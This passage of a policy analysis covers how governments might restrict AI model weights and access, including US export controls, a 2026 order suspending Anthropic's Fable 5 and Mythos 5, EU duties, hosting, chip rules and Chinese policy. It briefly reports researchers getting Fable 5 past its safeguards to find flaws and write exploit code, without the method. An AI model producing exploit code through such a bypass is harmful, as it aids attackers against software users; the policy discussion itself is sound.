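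The United States first put weights under export control in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while still letting trusted buyers get it. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Gomes points out that the rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each release of a better open model would have narrowed the rule.

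In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) explains the first exemption by saying that a file cannot be contained once it is public. That is a good reason to exempt old releases, but the exemption also covered future ones. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer, but not to post them publicly.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). A year later, BIS guidance (2026) still referred to its policy of not enforcing parts of the rule.

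### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department next tried to control access to closed models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify security flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On the evening of 12 June, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

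*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the former White House adviser David Sacks, who said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, the order took away an ability that people could still get from a Chinese company.

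The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

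The government therefore got a repair and several concessions, but only because Anthropic still controlled its model.

Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but they require a "release" of the technology. Fable 5 users get answers to their questions without seeing the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

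Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights better than it fits access to a model, because the weights are the technology itself. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The Act would give the government more power over closed models, but it wouldn't help control weights that people already have.

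The order also damaged trust in American suppliers. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 almost immediately afterward and promoted it as available without borders (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*). The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the order, but the order probably changed the advertising more than the products, because such models take more than a few days to build. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the order undercut the government's own campaign to sell American AI abroad.

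### What European and American law requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act treats open models more leniently unless they are very powerful. Developers of free and open-source models can skip some of the technical documentation that others must prepare, but must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model against attack, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that these duties become enforceable on 2 August 2026.

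A common estimate shows where that threshold lies:

*training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters, so a model with its design would cross the threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens. Models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time can therefore become quite capable before the presumption applies. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

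The Act covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has much less leverage over a Chinese startup with no business in Europe, and a recall can't retrieve downloaded copies. The Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to deal with the risks, but doesn't forbid publishing the weights. It leaves open whether an open release can ever satisfy that duty for a model that is good at hacking.

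The United States has no comparable federal law. California's frontier safety law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text setting out the White House's voluntary review of new models explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release.

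Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further.

| Proposal | Main power over developers | Likely difficulty with open or foreign weights |
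|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block models, without binding federal safety standards | The regulator would have to act before publication |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | A developer in China can publish without asking |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions | Evaluators can't work inside a company in Beijing, and criminals misuse models on purpose |
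| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligent systems and on listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development | Foreign development would continue |

An approval rule like Senator Schiff's would be well suited to regulating American open-weight developers, because it applies at the last point when anyone can still stop a release. Any of the four could work against a Chinese developer only through the American companies that host, sell or use its models.

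### Hosting sites

Governments can order a site such as Hugging Face to remove a model and refuse new copies. The site can find exact copies automatically by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from each file's contents. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and volunteers routinely change all the weights when they compress a model to fit on smaller computers. To catch altered copies, the site's staff would have to inspect or test uploads.

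As with the image generators, a removal order would mainly stop casual users. People could still get the files through BitTorrent or from ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese hosting site, which an American order doesn't bind.

The order would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers and companies have published many modified versions of Chinese models, and a site would have to decide how much of the original a modified version may contain. If the penalties were heavy, the site would probably delete borderline cases too.

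### Cloud providers and business users

Cloud companies that sell access to a particular model can stop offering it, or keep offering it and watch for misuse. When they rent out bare servers, they can see that a customer is using the chips but usually not which files are on the servers. A rule could therefore remove a model from the companies' own model services within days while hardly affecting its use on rented servers.

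Identity checks would make it harder to rent servers anonymously, and the US government already uses them in chip sales. Its conditions for selling some advanced chips to China require the buyer to screen its customers so that barred companies can't use the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). But an attacker needs only two servers to run GLM-5.3, so checks aimed at customers with thousands of chips would miss them. Checks on everyone who rents a server would cover a very large number of ordinary businesses.

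Moonshot AI's licence gives governments another way to restrict large hosts. Under the licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that customers might never see the terms. A government could forbid American companies to sign, which would prevent large hosts from lawfully offering Kimi K3 but would not affect individual downloads.

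The same article identifies a legal route to a broader ban. The Commerce Department can prohibit foreign technology that endangers American communications and computer systems. It used this power in June 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 against a category of Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. It could use the same power against Moonshot AI, or define a category of Chinese models that American firms may not host.

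### The proposals of July 2026

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes four such measures that the administration discussed in 2025, before Kimi K3 made them urgent.

| Measure | Whom it would affect | Effect on existing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them | Their American suppliers and partners | None |
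| Issue a security advisory against Chinese models | Cautious companies | None, unless users delete them |
| Let companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | American hosts | Fewer hosted services |
| Use supply-chain powers against Chinese open models | American companies that the rules name | Possibly a ban on business use |

Officials who worried about harming innovation stopped all four. By July some of those officials had left, and the idea of a ban resurfaced within days of Kimi K3's announcement.

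Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, then defended open models and ordinary distillation but accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for such copying. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that some Chinese companies would be listed.

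Officials also had diplomatic reasons to hesitate. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing. In early August, Axios described the question of Chinese open models as "far from resolved". A month later, *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) still described the listings and the hosting order as under consideration.

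Z.AI's experience suggests that putting a developer on the Entity List would not cut off American access to its models, although Axios expects it would. The Commerce Department put the company, then better known as Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, but Americans could still download its models, and Hugging Face's staff used one of them, GLM-5.2, in July 2026. The list restricts what Americans may send to a company, so it hurts a developer mainly by making chips and services harder to get.

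Every restriction Congress has enacted so far applies only to the government's own purchases, according to Sharma, who cites an order in the December 2025 defence bill to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Such rules are lawful and easy to enforce because the government is the customer. They protect its systems from flaws or bias in Chinese models, but they don't keep criminals from using those models.

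A ban on all business use would have the same limitation and cost much more. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled about 61% of the traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers can shop around for cheap models, so the share among all businesses is probably lower. Still, many businesses would have to pay more or rebuild their products.

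### Private users and free speech

To routinely enforce a ban on private possession, police would need the kind of surveillance that Andreessen feared. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban almost impossible to enforce.

A possession law can still be useful when police already have a suspect's computer. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Such a law covers a model that someone has altered for that purpose but leaves the general image generator it came from legal. A comparable law against hacking tools would be much harder to write, because attackers and defenders can use the same model to find software flaws.

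In the United States, a ban on downloading would also face constitutional challenges, and Sharma thinks it may not be lawful. Export rules already exempt software that is widely available to the public, and the Berman Amendment stops the president from using emergency sanctions powers to block "informational materials". According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, both reflect the First Amendment's protection of access to information. So the administration would probably need a new law from Congress to ban published weights as such.

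Courts have disagreed about whether encryption code is speech, and they haven't settled whether model weights are. If weights are speech, the legality of a ban would depend heavily on the government's reason for it. Courts generally allow a rule aimed at what code does rather than what it expresses, if the rule serves an important public interest and restricts little more speech than necessary. A limit on models that had shown dangerous hacking abilities in tests might meet that standard.

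A ban based on a model's opinions would be much less likely to survive in court. Just Security's article recommends that testers measure how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's views, because some of them deny the Tiananmen Square massacre. But in 1965, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans submit a written request before receiving communist propaganda from abroad.

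The court was more accommodating to the government in January 2025, when it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American business. It relied on the danger that China could collect Americans' data through the app. That reasoning might support limits on a Chinese company's online service, but a model running on an American's own computer doesn't send data to China.

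### Chip suppliers

Controls on chips take effect before there are any weights to restrict. A developer with fewer chips needs longer to train each model and can run fewer experiments. In simple form:

*training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)*

If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 145 days on 20,000 H100s and about 290 days on 10,000. A developer with 10,000 therefore publishes its model months later than one with 20,000, or trains a smaller model.

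This effect builds slowly because a developer keeps the chips it already has. It can also rent chips abroad, use less efficient domestic ones, or find methods that need less computing. An order against publication can work in a day, whereas a chip rule may not affect the best available open model for a year or more. A chip rule also affects harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so it slows medical research and translation tools along with hacking.

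Until November 2026, rented chips were a large gap in the American controls. BIS's May 2026 guidance stated that chips for a company headquartered in China needed a licence wherever it operated, but a Chinese developer could still rent time in someone else's data centre. Just Security cites Kratsios's allegation that Moonshot AI had used advanced chips in Thailand this way.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule to close this gap. The rule restricts chip sales to outside data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Data centres must find out who owns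 or controls their customers. The chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule as a way to stop Chinese AI companies from using American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American developers were cracking down on distillation at the same time. On 28 November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, expected that month, might slip to 2027. It also reported that the time between Moonshot AI's releases could grow from six months to twelve or more.

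Longer intervals would leave the best open model further behind on average, even if each new one were as close to the frontier as before:

*average distance behind = distance at release + half the time between releases*

If a model is four months behind at release, its average lag is seven months when the next model follows after six months, and ten when it follows after twelve. The longer interval would therefore give defenders three more months on average, provided no other developer released a comparable model in the meantime. These are forecasts, and companies with chip sales under way have until mid-February 2027 to get their licences, so it is too early to see the rule's full effect.

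Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that chip controls work at all. They point out that Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones during three years of tightening restrictions, and argue that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese companies might have caught up even faster with unlimited chips, and some apparently smuggled or rented the restricted ones.

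Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese developers lack the chips to serve many customers while also training new models. If they publish the weights, users can run the models on their own chips. Moderate chip controls may therefore encourage open releases, while controls tight enough to delay training would reduce them.

The effectiveness of chip controls also depends on Chinese policy. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, after Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials discouraged Chinese developers from buying it so that they would use domestic chips instead. If those chips become good enough, American controls will be much less effective.

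### China's decision

The Chinese government can stop Z.AI, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba from publishing model weights, which no American rule can do. Webster has no doubt that Chinese officials have this power. Because they didn't block the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, he infers that they considered the risks acceptable.

Beijing benefits from openness because free models put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring customers to Chinese cloud services and put pressure on American rivals' prices. Sharma compares this to the cheap loans China used to help Huawei sell telecoms equipment to poorer countries. A country that starts with a free Chinese model may later buy Chinese chips, training and cloud computing.

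President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise to keep publishing weights. But Webster points out that the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security without deciding in advance which comes first.

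China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public, and more than 700 models had been through this process by the end of 2025. These rules concern services inside China, where officials worry a great deal about political content, and weren't designed to control whether foreigners can download a model that is good at hacking.

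Export controls would be a more direct tool. The Trivium China Podcast discusses a *Financial Times* report that regulators led by China's commerce ministry were talking to large technology companies about tighter controls on AI models, including the transfer of weights abroad. China had already restricted the export of recommendation algorithms in 2020, while the United States was trying to force a sale of TikTok. An export ban on weights would in practice ban their publication, since foreigners could also download any file a developer posted for the Chinese public.

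Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to such a ban, because China monitors its internet so closely that anyone using a model to organise a revolt would be easy to trace. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change officials' minds. Eleven days after his article appeared, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Either officials accepted that risk as well, or nobody with the power to stop the release had examined it closely.

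An agreement between the two governments would be unusually easy to monitor in one respect, because anyone can see when a company publishes weights, whereas a country can hide a weapons programme. It would be harder for the governments to agree on which models are too dangerous and to trust each other's tests. A release that broke the agreement could not be undone, so inspectors would have to see the test results beforehand.

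The United States could offer to ease some chip controls or to continue holding off on listing Chinese companies, though officials who regard chips as a military matter would resist. China could offer to keep its most dangerous models closed and go on publishing the rest, which would preserve most of the goodwill and business it gains from open models.

But the Trump administration would be asking Beijing for a limit that it doesn't impose at home. Its framework doesn't restrict published models, and American companies such as Meta, Amazon and Reflection AI are releasing or planning open weights. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes the same safety tests for every model sold in the United States, wherever it comes from. Chinese officials could accept such a limit more easily than one that applied only to Chinese companies.
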